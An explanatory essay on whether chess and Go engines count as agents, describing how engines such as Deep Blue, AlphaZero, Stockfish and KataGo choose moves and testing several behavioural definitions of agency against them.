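# Are chess and Go engines agents, although they work only inside a game?

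## The dispute, and how a game engine chooses a move

Chess and Go engines are computer programs that take a position in a game and return a move. On 21 May 2026, in the Tanner Lecture on Human Values at Linacre College, Oxford, the historian Yuval Noah Harari called them agents, meaning systems that act, as opposed to tools that others use. He argued that they decide on their own moves and have found strategies that human players had missed for thousands of years. He also raised the objection that an engine works only on a board that people designed, with electricity that people generate. He replied that every known intelligence, including human intelligence, depends on an environment it did not make. Sina's *尤瓦尔·赫拉利最新演讲* (2026) carries an edited Chinese transcript of the lecture, and Video Highlight's *AI has hacked the code of human civilization* summarizes the recording in English.

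Much of this dispute is about verbs such as "decide", "learn" and "invent". These are everyday words for things people do, but engineers also use them as shorthand for operations they can write out in full. These operations are unusually well documented for game engines, so we can examine how an engine gets from a position to a move before asking whether the everyday words fit.

### From a position to a move

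A chess engine receives a position, which consists of where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, and a few facts that the board does not show, such as whether a king may still castle. It uses the rules in its code to list the legal moves. For each move, it works out the resulting position, lists the opponent's legal replies, works out the positions after those, and so on. Building this branching tree of possible continuations is called search.

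In most positions, the engine cannot extend the tree to the end of the game. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so four turns already make about 1.5 million lines of play. Wherever the engine stops, an evaluation function gives the position a number, high if it is good for the engine and low if it is bad. The engine compares these numbers to choose a move. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces this pairing of search and evaluation to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the same design.

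When the engine compares the numbers, it has to account for the opponent's replies. Suppose it has two moves, A and B, and looks one reply ahead. After A, one reply leads to a position worth +3 to the engine and another leads to −2. After B, the replies lead to +1 and 0. A competent opponent will choose the reply with the lower number, so A is worth −2 and B is worth 0. The engine therefore plays B, even though the best outcome, +3, is only possible after A.

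This rule is called minimax. The engine takes the minimum of the values below at the opponent's turns and the maximum at its own, carrying the numbers up the tree to the moves available now. The rule assumes that the opponent scores positions as the engine does and will find the best reply. Move A might have been the better choice against a beginner who would overlook the −2 reply, but plain minimax has no way to account for such a mistake.

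The engine can often get the same answer with less work. Suppose it examines B first and calculates that B is worth 0. It then turns to A, and the first reply it examines leads to −2. It can reject A without examining the other reply, because the opponent can already hold A to −2 or worse. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, returns a move with the same value as the one full minimax would choose. The shortcut saves nothing here if the engine examines the +3 reply first, so chess programmers have put a lot of effort into the order in which their programs examine moves.

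So far, only the list of legal moves is specific to chess. In the older engines, the chess knowledge was mostly in the evaluation function, which people wrote. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how this worked in Stockfish, the open-source program that won the 2016 computer chess championship. Stockfish scored a position on many features, including the value of the pieces, pawn structure, king safety and possession of both bishops. Each feature had a weight, which the developers set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, and the evaluation was the weighted sum. This sum was reliable only in quiet positions, so the program first played out any pending captures in a small extra search. It also had a book of opening moves, and for endings with six pieces or fewer (sometimes seven) it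 could look up optimal moves in a table.

Deep Blue took the same approach in hardware. Its designers aimed to build in every evaluation term from the chess books, plus terms for every known weakness of computer players, according to their slides in the archive of Hot Chips, a conference on chip design. The machine had 30 computers with 16 special chess chips each and examined an average of 200 million positions a second. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Kasparov's rate at two positions a second.

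### Policy and value networks

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and the player who controls more of the board wins. The methods that worked for chess did badly in Go. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, name two obstacles, the enormous search space and the great difficulty of judging what a position or a move is worth. A chess player can begin to judge a position by counting pieces, but the stones in Go are all alike, and their worth depends on the pattern around them.

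The London company DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program in that paper, which used a neural network for each obstacle. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the outputs fit a set of examples. AlphaGo's policy network took in a position and gave each legal move a probability of being the one to play, so the search could skip most of the tree and concentrate on a few plausible moves. The value network took in a position and returned one number estimating who would win from there, so the search could stop long before the end of the game.

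Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues recount in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it through games against itself. The value network learned to predict the winners of these self-play games. In March 2016 a version of this program beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in Seoul. Some of its moves startled the commentators, above all the 37th of the second game.

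The same paper introduces a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and merged the two networks into one with two outputs. To test the value of human examples, the researchers trained a second network of the same design on expert moves. This network was better at predicting professionals' moves but was the weaker player. AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training, so it was not improving by imitating people more and more closely.

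### Self-play and reward

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented at the end of 2017, applied this method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. It trains in a loop.

At the start the network's parameters are random, so its moves are close to random too. The program plays a game against itself, running a search before each move. When the game ends, the result under the rules is the reward: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. No teacher comments on individual moves, and the program receives no credit for winning a queen or holding the centre. For every position in the game, it stores the probabilities that the search gave to the moves (π in the paper) and the final result for the player whose turn it was (z).

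Then comes the learning step. For each stored position the network produces its own move probabilities, p, and its own estimate of the result, v. A formula measures how far off they were:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the result. If the network estimated v = 0.6, the error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the player went on to win and (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56 if the player lost. The second term gets smaller as the network's move probabilities get closer to those of the search. The third term penalises large parameters, which discourages the network from memorising particular games. In it, θ stands for all the parameters, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and the constant c sets the strength of the penalty. The training program adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce l, and the next games use the new network.

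A program can improve by training its network to imitate its own search, because the search looks ahead and so usually finds better moves than the network alone would suggest. As the network learns to match the search, it begins to propose immediately the moves that previously took hundreds of trial continuations to find. The next search starts from these better proposals and gets further.

The +1 for a win enters the first term of a formula after the game is over, and it only affects the direction in which the parameters change. "Reward" is a slightly misleading word for it, because the program receives nothing when it wins.

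For chess, this loop ran through 44 million games in nine hours. The speed was due as much to DeepMind's hardware as to the method, since 5,000 of Google's specialised processors generated the games. The finished program then played 100 games against the 2016 champion version of Stockfish and lost none.

Silver and colleagues say that AlphaZero had no knowledge of chess beyond the rules, and they list what that covers. The program was given the complete rules, which it used during its search to work out the position after each move, recognise when a game was over and score it. The researchers arranged the network's inputs and outputs to match the grid of the board and the ways the pieces move. They used the typical number of legal moves in each game to set the amount of random variation in training, and they counted over-long games of chess and shogi as draws. So AlphaZero started with no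 knowledge of strategy, but people supplied the structure of the game, including what counts as winning. DeepMind trained separate networks for chess, shogi and Go, so although the algorithm is general, a trained AlphaZero plays only one game.

### Which move the search examines next

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search instead of minimax, and the difference matters for working out where in the machine a move is decided. The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older versions of the method, which judged a position by playing it out to the end with partly random moves. AlphaZero uses its network's value output instead of these playouts.

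The search builds its tree one position at a time. On each pass, it starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, returning a value and a set of move probabilities. The search then goes back up the path, adding one to each move's visit count and updating its average value.

At each fork on the way down it must pick a branch, and it does so by a fixed rule. In a position s, it takes the move a for which Q(s, a) + U(s, a) is largest, where

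U(s, a) = c_puct · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions evaluated so far beneath move a, from the point of view of the player making the move. P(s, a) is the prior, the probability that the network assigned to the move when it first evaluated the position. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N(s) is the total for all moves from that position. The constant c_puct sets how much weight the bonus U carries against the average Q. The search therefore favours moves that have done well so far, and moves that the network rated highly but the search has not yet tried much. The bonus shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so in the long run the choice depends on the average.

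In a small example with c_puct set to 1, the search has made 16 visits from some position: 15 to move X, which has a prior of 0.8 and an average value of 0.30, and one to move Y, which has a prior of 0.2 and an average value of 0.20. The bonus for X is 0.8 × 4 / 16 = 0.20, for a total of 0.50. The bonus for Y is 0.2 × 4 / 2 = 0.40, for a total of 0.60. The search therefore examines Y next, although X has the higher average and prior. If the new position under Y is valued at −0.40, Y's average falls to −0.10, its bonus to about 0.27, and its total to about 0.17. X's total is now about 0.51, so the search goes back to X.

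People chose this rule largely because it worked. Charles University's *NPFL122, Lecture 10* (2021) notes that AlphaZero's exploration constant grows slightly with the number of visits, that the paper reports no experiments supporting the values it uses, and that none of the AlphaZero papers discusses why the formula differs from the older one it is based on. The developers of Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), a volunteer project that rebuilt AlphaZero's chess program as open-source software, changed how the search values a move it has not yet visited. Such a move has no average, and AlphaZero counts it as a draw. According to Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, Leela instead starts from the value of the position and subtracts an amount, on the reasoning that moves the search has not reached are probably worse than those it has.

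When time runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits. Choosing the move with the highest average would be riskier, because that average might come from only two lucky visits.

Although the search relies on averages, it still accounts for an opponent who picks the worst reply for you, because it does not try the replies equally often. At the opponent's turns it applies the same rule from the opponent's side, so it tries the reply that is worst for you most often. In the example with A and B, the plain average of the replies is 0.5 for both moves. But if 18 of 20 visits under A go to the −2 reply and two go to the +3, the average for A is −1.5. If the visits under B divide in the same way, its average is 0.1, so the search chooses B, as minimax did. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging also suits neural networks better, because the errors in their evaluations tend to cancel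 out over many positions, whereas minimax carries the largest error to the top of the tree.

The two kinds of engine search very different numbers of positions. In the 2017 match, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. At one minute a move, that is around 4.8 million positions for AlphaZero and 4.2 billion for Stockfish.

### Training and play

An engine is first trained and then used to play, and many claims about what engines do are true of only one of these phases. The parameters change constantly during training but normally stay fixed during play. AlphaZero uses the same network on move 60 as on move 1, and if an opponent discovers a line that beats it, the loss does not change the parameters.

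AlphaZero also uses chance differently in training and in match play. Only in training does it try moves out in order to learn. There it picks each move with a probability proportional to its visits, and it adds random noise to the priors at the top of the tree so that moves with low priors are still tried occasionally. In match play it drops both and takes the most-visited move.

Some things do change during a game. The tree grows with every pass, and its visit counts and averages are new to that game because they come from the position on the board. Version 18 of Stockfish has a recent addition that its developers call "Correction History". According to the release notes, the program adjusts its evaluations during a search using patterns it has found in that same search. One could call this very short-lived learning. The adjustments are stored outside the network, whose parameters don't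 change.

Silver and colleagues measured how much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from its fixed network and how much from the search it did during play. They used the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of the time. With search, the program was rated 5,185. When it just played the move the network gave the highest probability, it was rated 3,055, a little below the first AlphaGo. The network alone was already a strong player, but the full program would beat it practically every time. Leela users can repeat the comparison themselves, since Lc0 version 0.32 includes "policyhead" among its search methods, which plays from the network's policy output.

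This is evidence against the view that an engine looks up moves stored during training. In a position that never arose in training, the network makes first guesses, and the search often overturns them after examining that position. Whether this process amounts to a decision is a separate question.

### From Deep Blue to the engines of 2026

AlphaZero had the rules of the game in its code and consulted them at every step of the search. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, searched without them. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes a network that turns the board (or, for video games, the screen) into a hidden state, a list of numbers that has no fixed meaning and need not resemble a board. A second part of the system takes a hidden state and a possible move and predicts the next hidden state. From each such state, the program predicts a policy,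 a value and a reward, and the search runs entirely on these predictions. MuZero learned a model good enough for planning, so the common claim that it learned the rules is roughly right. It still played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level. The real game ran outside the model and still supplied the available moves and the results.

Today's engines descend from both lines. Stockfish has an "efficiently updatable" neural network (NNUE) that is small and fast enough for an alpha-beta search through huge numbers of positions. Its developers began training the network on data from the Leela project with version 14, and they removed the last of the handwritten evaluation in version 16.1, in 2024. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260131-1146* (2026) records the official release of version 18 on 31 January 2026. On the best hardware, that version examines more than 500 million positions a second.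 Version 19, released later that year, gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18. According to the Stockfish team, the training used hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network.

Leela has kept AlphaZero's scheme but changed the network. Since 2022 it has used a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Matovic's *Lc0 Blog Post* quotes the project's own blog, which puts the gain from this change at nearly 300 Elo for the policy output alone. The value output now gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and another output estimates how many moves remain.

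KataGo is an open-source Go engine by David Wu and other contributors. Its release list had reached version 1.18.1 in 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that KataGo, too, received transformer networks that year. Its training has never really stopped, and in the notes to a May 2026 release, the developers invite users to donate spare computing time to it. Players get the improvements by downloading a new file, and the copy already on their computer does not change.

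| Engine | What people supplied | What training produced | What stays fixed during a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Rules, alpha-beta search, evaluation terms from chess books | Little; engineers set and tuned the weights | Evaluation terms and their weights |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Rules, tree search, expert games, handmade input features | Policy network and value network | Both networks |
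| AlphaZero (2017) | Rules, tree search, board encoding | One network per game, giving policy and value | The network |
| MuZero (2019) | Tree search, observations, available moves, results | Policy, value and a model of what each move leads to | The network and the model |
| Stockfish 19 (2026) | Rules, alpha-beta search with chess-specific refinements, choice of input features | Evaluation network, from positions that a Leela network scored | The network; corrections to its scores vary |
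| Leela (Lc0 0.32) | Rules, tree search, board encoding | Transformer giving policy, win/draw/loss and moves left | The network |
| KataGo 1.18 (2026) | Rules, tree search, some handmade training positions | Network giving policy and value, now also as a transformer | The network |

The second column of the table shows engines relying steadily less on human knowledge, down to MuZero. After that the trend is less consistent. Stockfish, currently the strongest chess engine, no longer uses a handwritten evaluation, but its search is still full of human ideas about chess. KataGo learns mainly from self-play, but its developers have intervened where self-play wasn't enough. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website of annotated games from research on the weaknesses of Go programs, gives the example of the "flying dagger", a very complicated corner opening that earlier engines were known to misplay.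 KataGo's developers addressed this by training it on positions that people had constructed by hand.

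## Definitions of an agent that look only at behaviour

Knowing how an engine chooses its moves does not settle whether it is an agent, because the word has a broad sense and a narrow one. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains that, in the broad sense, an agent is anything with the capacity to act. In the narrow sense, an agent must act intentionally, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Because it is hard to establish whether a machine has any of these, many AI researchers prefer definitions that refer only to what a system does, or to what it would do if circumstances changed.

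Five of these definitions are precise enough to test on a stone, a thermostat, Stockfish and AlphaZero. The stone is an easy case, since a definition that made it an agent would be useless. The thermostat is harder because it has an input, an output and something like a goal. It senses a room's temperature and switches the heating to keep the room near a set value. But it would be disappointing if chess engines were agents only in the way thermostats are.

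### The engineering definition

Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard AI textbook, apply the word to anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. What the agent takes in at a given moment is a percept. Its behaviour is a function that assigns an action to every possible history of percepts. A set of George Mason University slides on *Intelligent Agents* writes this as

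f : P* → A

where P* is the set of all sequences of percepts and A is the set of actions.

For a chess engine, the percepts are the successive positions and the time on the clock, and the actions are moves. In principle, one could write out f, the function from percept sequences to actions, as a table. Russell and Norvig estimate that the table for chess would have at least 10^150 entries, while the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. The table would record only which move the engine makes after each sequence of percepts, so an alpha-beta program and a tree-search program that always chose the same moves would have the same f.

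Stockfish and AlphaZero are clearly agents on this definition, and so are thermostats, which the slides list alongside humans and robots. Even a rolling stone could count, although it has no sensors, because "can be viewed as" is loose enough for a reader to call the slope a percept and the rolling an action. Russell and Norvig observe that one could also view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when given "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They offer the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems and deny that it divides the world into agents and everything else.

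They do give a test for when it is useful to call something an agent. A taxi driver can treat another vehicle as an agent or as just an object that obeys the laws of physics. Treating it as an agent is right if its behaviour is best described as maximising some measure of success that depends on what the driver does. Their example is a chess opponent, who succeeds when the other player fails. A chess engine fits this description even if it plays badly, because a system can be an agent without being a good one.

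Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, wanted a narrower definition. They point out that every computer program is an agent if an environment is whatever supplies input and receives output. They define an autonomous agent as part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". Its actions must also affect what it senses later.

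A payroll program does not meet this definition, because its output does not normally affect its later input and because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. A spell checker run on a finished document fails for the same reasons, but one that corrected a person's spelling as they typed might qualify.

An engine playing a game passes this test, because its move changes the position, the opponent replies to the new position, and the result is the engine's next input. But many people use Stockfish to analyse a single position, read the evaluation and close the program. Used that way, it resembles the payroll program. The same program would therefore be an agent in a match and an ordinary program in analysis. This fits Franklin and Graesser's view that a system is an agent only relative to an environment. Their example is a robot with only visual sensors, which is not an agent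 in the dark.

Franklin and Graesser count goals that a designer built in as part of an agent's "own agenda", so the goal of winning at chess is enough. Definitions that require an agent to have needs or to maintain itself are much stricter on this point. Franklin and Graesser also say that no other entity should have to feed an agent its input or interpret its output. Stockfish receives positions from a separate interface program, which also displays its moves, so it meets this condition only if the interface counts as part of the system.

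A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent more easily than Stockfish does. They accept this, remarking that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes", and concede that their class of agents is probably too large to be useful unless it is subdivided.

### Dennett's chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour someone can explain and predict, at least sometimes, by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. His main example is a chess computer, and he describes three ways its opponent might try to predict its next move.

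From the physical stance, the opponent would use the laws of nature to trace the machine's electrical state forward. This would work in principle but take an enormous amount of work. From the design stance, the opponent would follow the program's instructions and assume that the hardware carries them out. Dennett thought that the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to predict this way. That leaves the intentional stance, in which the opponent assumes that the machine has certain goals (checkmate, winning pieces) and information (the position, the rules), and asks what the most rational move would be.

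If a beginner leaves a queen undefended against Stockfish, anyone who knows chess can predict within a second that Stockfish will take it. Making the same prediction by tracing the program's calculations would mean working through millions of positions.

Dennett lists the method's limits. It fails when the predictor is worse than the machine at finding the best move, as every human player is against today's engines. A grandmaster often cannot say which move Stockfish will play. People can still make coarser predictions, for instance that it will not overlook a mate in two and that it will beat them. The method also fails when the design has a flaw. Before KataGo's developers trained it on the "flying dagger" opening, someone who assumed that Go engines would play this opening well would have been wrong. A person who knew how the engines had learned might have predicted their play better from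 the design stance.

For Dennett, a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone who is trying to predict its behaviour. The same person can take the intentional stance towards a chess computer when playing against it, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. Dennett does not claim that the computer really has beliefs, and the predictions are the same whether one ascribes "beliefs" or "information" to it. He calls its rationality "pinched and artificial" because it only plays chess, unlike any person or animal. He thinks this narrowness makes the computer a poor model of a human mind, but he still counts it as an intentional system.

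Treating the stone this way adds nothing, since we can already predict it well from physics. The thermostat is again a harder case. Bennett points out in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that we can say a thermostat closed its switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65 and thought that closing the switch would help. His answer is a "unity condition". An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different stimuli. We are unlikely to find a physiological feature that these episodes share and the rest of the animal's behaviour lacks, but the goal of getting food unifies them. In a thermostat, one simple mechanism already explains every case, so mentioning a goal adds nothing.

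Engines largely meet this condition. A queen sacrifice, a quiet king move and a long defence of a worse ending have little in common on the board except that each serves the result of the game. However, a short mechanical description also covers all of AlphaZero's moves, namely that it plays the move its search visited most. This description is always true, but no one can use it to predict a move without running the search.

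### A Bayesian comparison of goals and mechanisms

"Easier to predict" is vague, and Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, replace it with a calculation. They compare two ways of describing the same record of inputs and outputs. A device description states directly which output follows which input. An agent description states a goal and assumes that the system mostly chooses the best action for reaching it. An observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely can apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

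P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability that the goal-based descriptions, taken together, gave to the observed behaviour. M_d is the same figure for the device descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The four possible goals were the four balloons. The device descriptions were rules that chose a direction from the last step taken and the kind of cell in front. In one trial, the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The paper gives probabilities as negative natural logarithms, so a lower number means a better explanation, and the scores were 11.31 for the goals and 18.16 for the devices. Converting them gives

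M_g = e^(−11.31) ≈ 0.0000122

M_d = e^(−18.16) ≈ 0.000000013

The path was about 940 times as probable under the goal-based account as under the mechanical one, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 0.999.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the scores were 37.48 for the goals and 18.01 for the devices, so the probability that it was an agent was less than one in 200 million. Both accounts fit a hundred random steps badly, with scores of 144.11 and 141.64, and the probability of an agent was 8%. A system does not have to act perfectly to count as an agent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as one, because the device rules explained its detour even worse than the goals did.

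The paper discusses Dennett's examples informally. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are the better description. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions.

The third example is AlphaGo's policy network playing without any search. It is purely reactive, taking in a position and producing a move. Orseau and colleagues nevertheless think it strongly invites the intentional stance, because a mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary parameters, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. So a system can be an agent on this definition without looking ahead. If the bare network is an agent, so is the full program, which plays far better and so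 fits the goal more closely.

The grid calculation is hard to apply to chess and Go. It requires the best actions for each goal, and nobody knows the best move in most positions in either game. An investigator would have to use a stronger engine's moves as an approximation.

A deeper difficulty is how to measure a description's length. AlphaZero's parameters fill a large file, but the program that produced them is fairly short. It consists of the rules of chess, the search, the training loop and some random numbers. "Run this program and play the result" is a mechanical description, and it would predict every move exactly. Orseau and colleagues note that if an observer ignores computing time, any agent has a mechanical description only slightly longer than the goal-based one, because a device can contain a planner. They suggest also counting the time needed to make a prediction from each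 description. AlphaZero's training used thousands of processors, so this would again favour the goal-based description. But then the verdict depends partly on how much computing the observer can do, and an observer with unlimited time would have much less reason to call AlphaZero an agent.

### Adapting to different consequences

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that the comparison in *Agents and Devices* considers only what a system actually does, so it could count a rock as an agent if the rock happened to be the right size to block a pipe and was therefore very good at stopping water. They add that the comparison cannot work for a system with only two or three possible behaviours, because the system's description is already as short as it can be. Neither problem is serious for chess engines, which choose among about 35 moves dozens of times a game and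 could not beat strong opponents a hundred times by accident. But the rock example led Kenton and colleagues to define an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects on the world. This definition gives quite different results for engines.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. If the experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will choose left. The rock, by contrast, would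 stay as it was if someone widened the pipe.

Kenton and colleagues turn this into an experimental procedure. For each variable, such as the mouse's move or whether it gets the cheese, they add a "mechanism" variable for the rule that sets its value. The move is a decision if its rule changes when the experimenter changes the rule for getting the cheese, and if this response disappears once the move no longer affects anything. The procedure also separates ends from means. If the mouse's position did not affect whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so position matters to the mouse only as a means.

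A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Similarly, they count the process of training a system by reward as an agent, but generally not the resulting policy, because its parameters no longer change.

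We can try this on AlphaZero by supposing that chess changes so that the player who gives checkmate loses. In training, the program would adapt without human help. The rewards would change sign, the value estimates would follow, and after enough games the network would propose moves that force the opponent to give checkmate. But if training has finished and the organisers of a match change only how they score the games, the engine will keep giving checkmate and losing, whereas a human player could adapt after hearing one sentence about the new rule.

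An engine that searches is a less clear case than a frozen network, because it uses the rules in its code during play. If a programmer edits these rules so that giving checkmate loses the game, the engine will avoid giving any checkmate that its search reaches. But its network, trained on ordinary chess, will still give high scores to positions that were good under the old rules. The same is true of Stockfish, so both engines would adapt a little, near the end of the game. MuZero would not adapt even this much, because its search relies on a learned model that only further training can change.

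It is debatable whether this partial adaptation counts. Kenton and colleagues allow that a system must be made aware of a change before it can respond, and the edit might be the only way to make an engine aware. But someone who rewrites part of a program is building a different device, much as the thermostat's designers would. The second reading seems closer to what Kenton and colleagues intended, since they distinguish an existing system from one that its makers would have built instead.

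The definition also separates AlphaZero from Stockfish. AlphaZero's training loop adapts by itself once it has the new rules. Stockfish would need its developers to rework the search and supply new training positions before it could adapt fully, so in its case the agent is a system that includes people.

Animal behaviour can also fail the test. Russell and Norvig describe the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and then comes out to drag the caterpillar inside. If an experimenter moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks the burrow again, even after dozens of repetitions. Like the finished engine, the individual wasp does not change this routine, although natural selection could.

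### The thermostat problem

The table applies the definitions to the four systems and covers AlphaZero in two phases. None of these works discusses Stockfish, so its row is inferred from the definitions, as are most of the entries for AlphaZero.

| System | Russell and Norvig | Franklin and Graesser | Dennett | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | No, on any useful reading | No | No; physics does better | Device | No |
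| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Possible, with little gain | On the knife edge | No; yes together with its designers |
| Stockfish in a match | Yes | Yes, if the interface is included | Yes | Agent | Not by itself; yes together with its developers |
| AlphaZero in a match | Yes | Yes, if the interface is included | Yes | Agent | Not by itself, or only partly |
| AlphaZero in training | Yes | Yes | Yes, once it plays well | Device at first, agent later | Yes, from the start |

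The last two columns give different answers about when AlphaZero is an agent. At the start of training its moves are close to random, and Orseau and colleagues' method gave random behaviour only an 8% chance of coming from an agent. By the end, the goal of winning is by far the simplest explanation of its moves. For Kenton and colleagues, the training system is an agent from the first game because it would adapt to different rules, but the finished player is not an agent because it would not adapt. Orseau and colleagues' definition picks out a pattern in the moves that makes sense in light of a goal, while Kenton and colleagues' picks out the process that produces this pattern and could have produced another.

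The charge that behavioural definitions admit too much is fair against the first two columns. If thermostats qualify, then "chess engines are agents" is true but barely informative, and nobody who doubts that engines are agents doubts that they have inputs and outputs. Franklin and Graesser exclude payroll programs, but their extra conditions do not separate an engine from a thermostat.

Kenton and colleagues' definition excludes both the thermostat and the finished engine, for the same reason. Anyone who wants to call Stockfish an agent but not the thermostat therefore needs some other difference between them. Dennett, Bennett, and Orseau and colleagues supply one. The thermostat's mechanism is as simple as its goal, whereas the engine's is vastly more complicated than "win the game". This difference is real, and measurable in simple cases, but it is a matter of degree and depends on what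 the observer can compute.

Another response is to accept the large class and sort it into grades. Tallam (2025), in *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI*, divides AI systems into reactive ones, which respond to inputs without planning; goal-directed ones, which optimise an explicit reward; and self-directed ones, which set and refine their own objectives. Tallam's example of a goal-directed system is AlphaZero. That classification is sensible, but the scheme has no test comparable to the calculation or the experiment in the other papers. A test might be needed for systems like AlphaGo's policy network, which does not plan, as in the reactive grade, but plays as if to win, as in the goal-directed one.

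### Whether there is a fact of the matter

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that such disagreements are unavoidable. It uses four conditions for agency, drawn largely from earlier work in philosophy and biology. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Checking any of these conditions, it argues, first requires a choice that the system itself does not dictate. Together these choices make up a reference frame.

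We could draw the boundary of a game-playing agent around the network alone, the network and the search, or the whole training system. The source of a move could be the engine or its programmers, depending on what we include in the causal model. Kenton and colleagues similarly note that adding or removing a variable can change what counts as a decision under their procedure. Any behaviour also fits some goal, even that of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. Abel and colleagues use this example, and we could describe the thermostat as having that temperature as its goal. We therefore need a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness, to decide which goals are meaningful.

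Adaptivity is the condition that matters most for an engine in play. Whether a fixed policy adapts depends on the frame of reference. It adapts all the time if adapting means giving different outputs for different inputs, but never if it means changing the output for the same input. Stockfish replies differently to 1. e4 and 1. d4, and two people can disagree about whether this is adapting while agreeing on every fact about the program.

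Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They have not yet formally defined a frame or proved their claim, and they leave open how to choose a frame. They also call the choices involved "arbitrary", which is stronger than their examples support. Speed depends on a frame of reference too, but it has a right answer once the frame is fixed, and some frames are plainly better than others for most purposes. Someone about to play Stockfish has good reason to draw the boundary around the program and treat it as trying to win. But if they want to explain why it tries to win and not to lose, they have good reason to include the people and the training that made it. The question "Is Stockfish an agent?" leaves the boundary unspecified, and part of the dispute about engines comes from people answering different versions of it.

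### How large an environment the definitions require

None of these definitions requires an agent's environment to be natural or large. Dennett's chess computer has the rules and the starting position as its constraints. The agents of Orseau and colleagues act on a small grid with four balloons, and the mouse's environment has only three squares, far fewer than a chessboard.

Russell and Norvig argue that what matters is how complex the relationship is between an agent's behaviour, its percepts and its measure of success. This is their reply to a reader who might object that keyboard input and screen output are not a real environment. A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt works in the physical world, but it can assume that the lighting is constant and that the parts are of a few familiar kinds, and it can only accept or reject them. A program that gathers news on the internet handles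 no physical objects, but its environment is far more complicated.

Some researchers also restrict where an agent can act. Franklin and Graesser quote a 1995 definition by Pattie Maes, in which autonomous agents inhabit a "complex dynamic environment", and a 1991 one by Brustoloni, which requires purposeful action "in the real world". A chessboard is complex, but it changes only when someone moves, so it is unclear whether engines meet Maes's definition. Brustoloni's excludes them because they act only inside computers, not because chess is narrow, so it also excludes programs that work across the whole internet.

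## Whether an engine makes its own decisions

Harari's idea of an agent is stricter than most of these definitions. According to Sina's transcript of the Oxford lecture, he requires an agent to decide for itself, to learn and change in ways its makers did not foresee, and to invent things. He does not require it to be conscious. An atom bomb is powerful, but it cannot learn or invent anything, and people choose its target. In a 2024 interview, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari draws the same contrast with the printing press, whose owners decide what to print.

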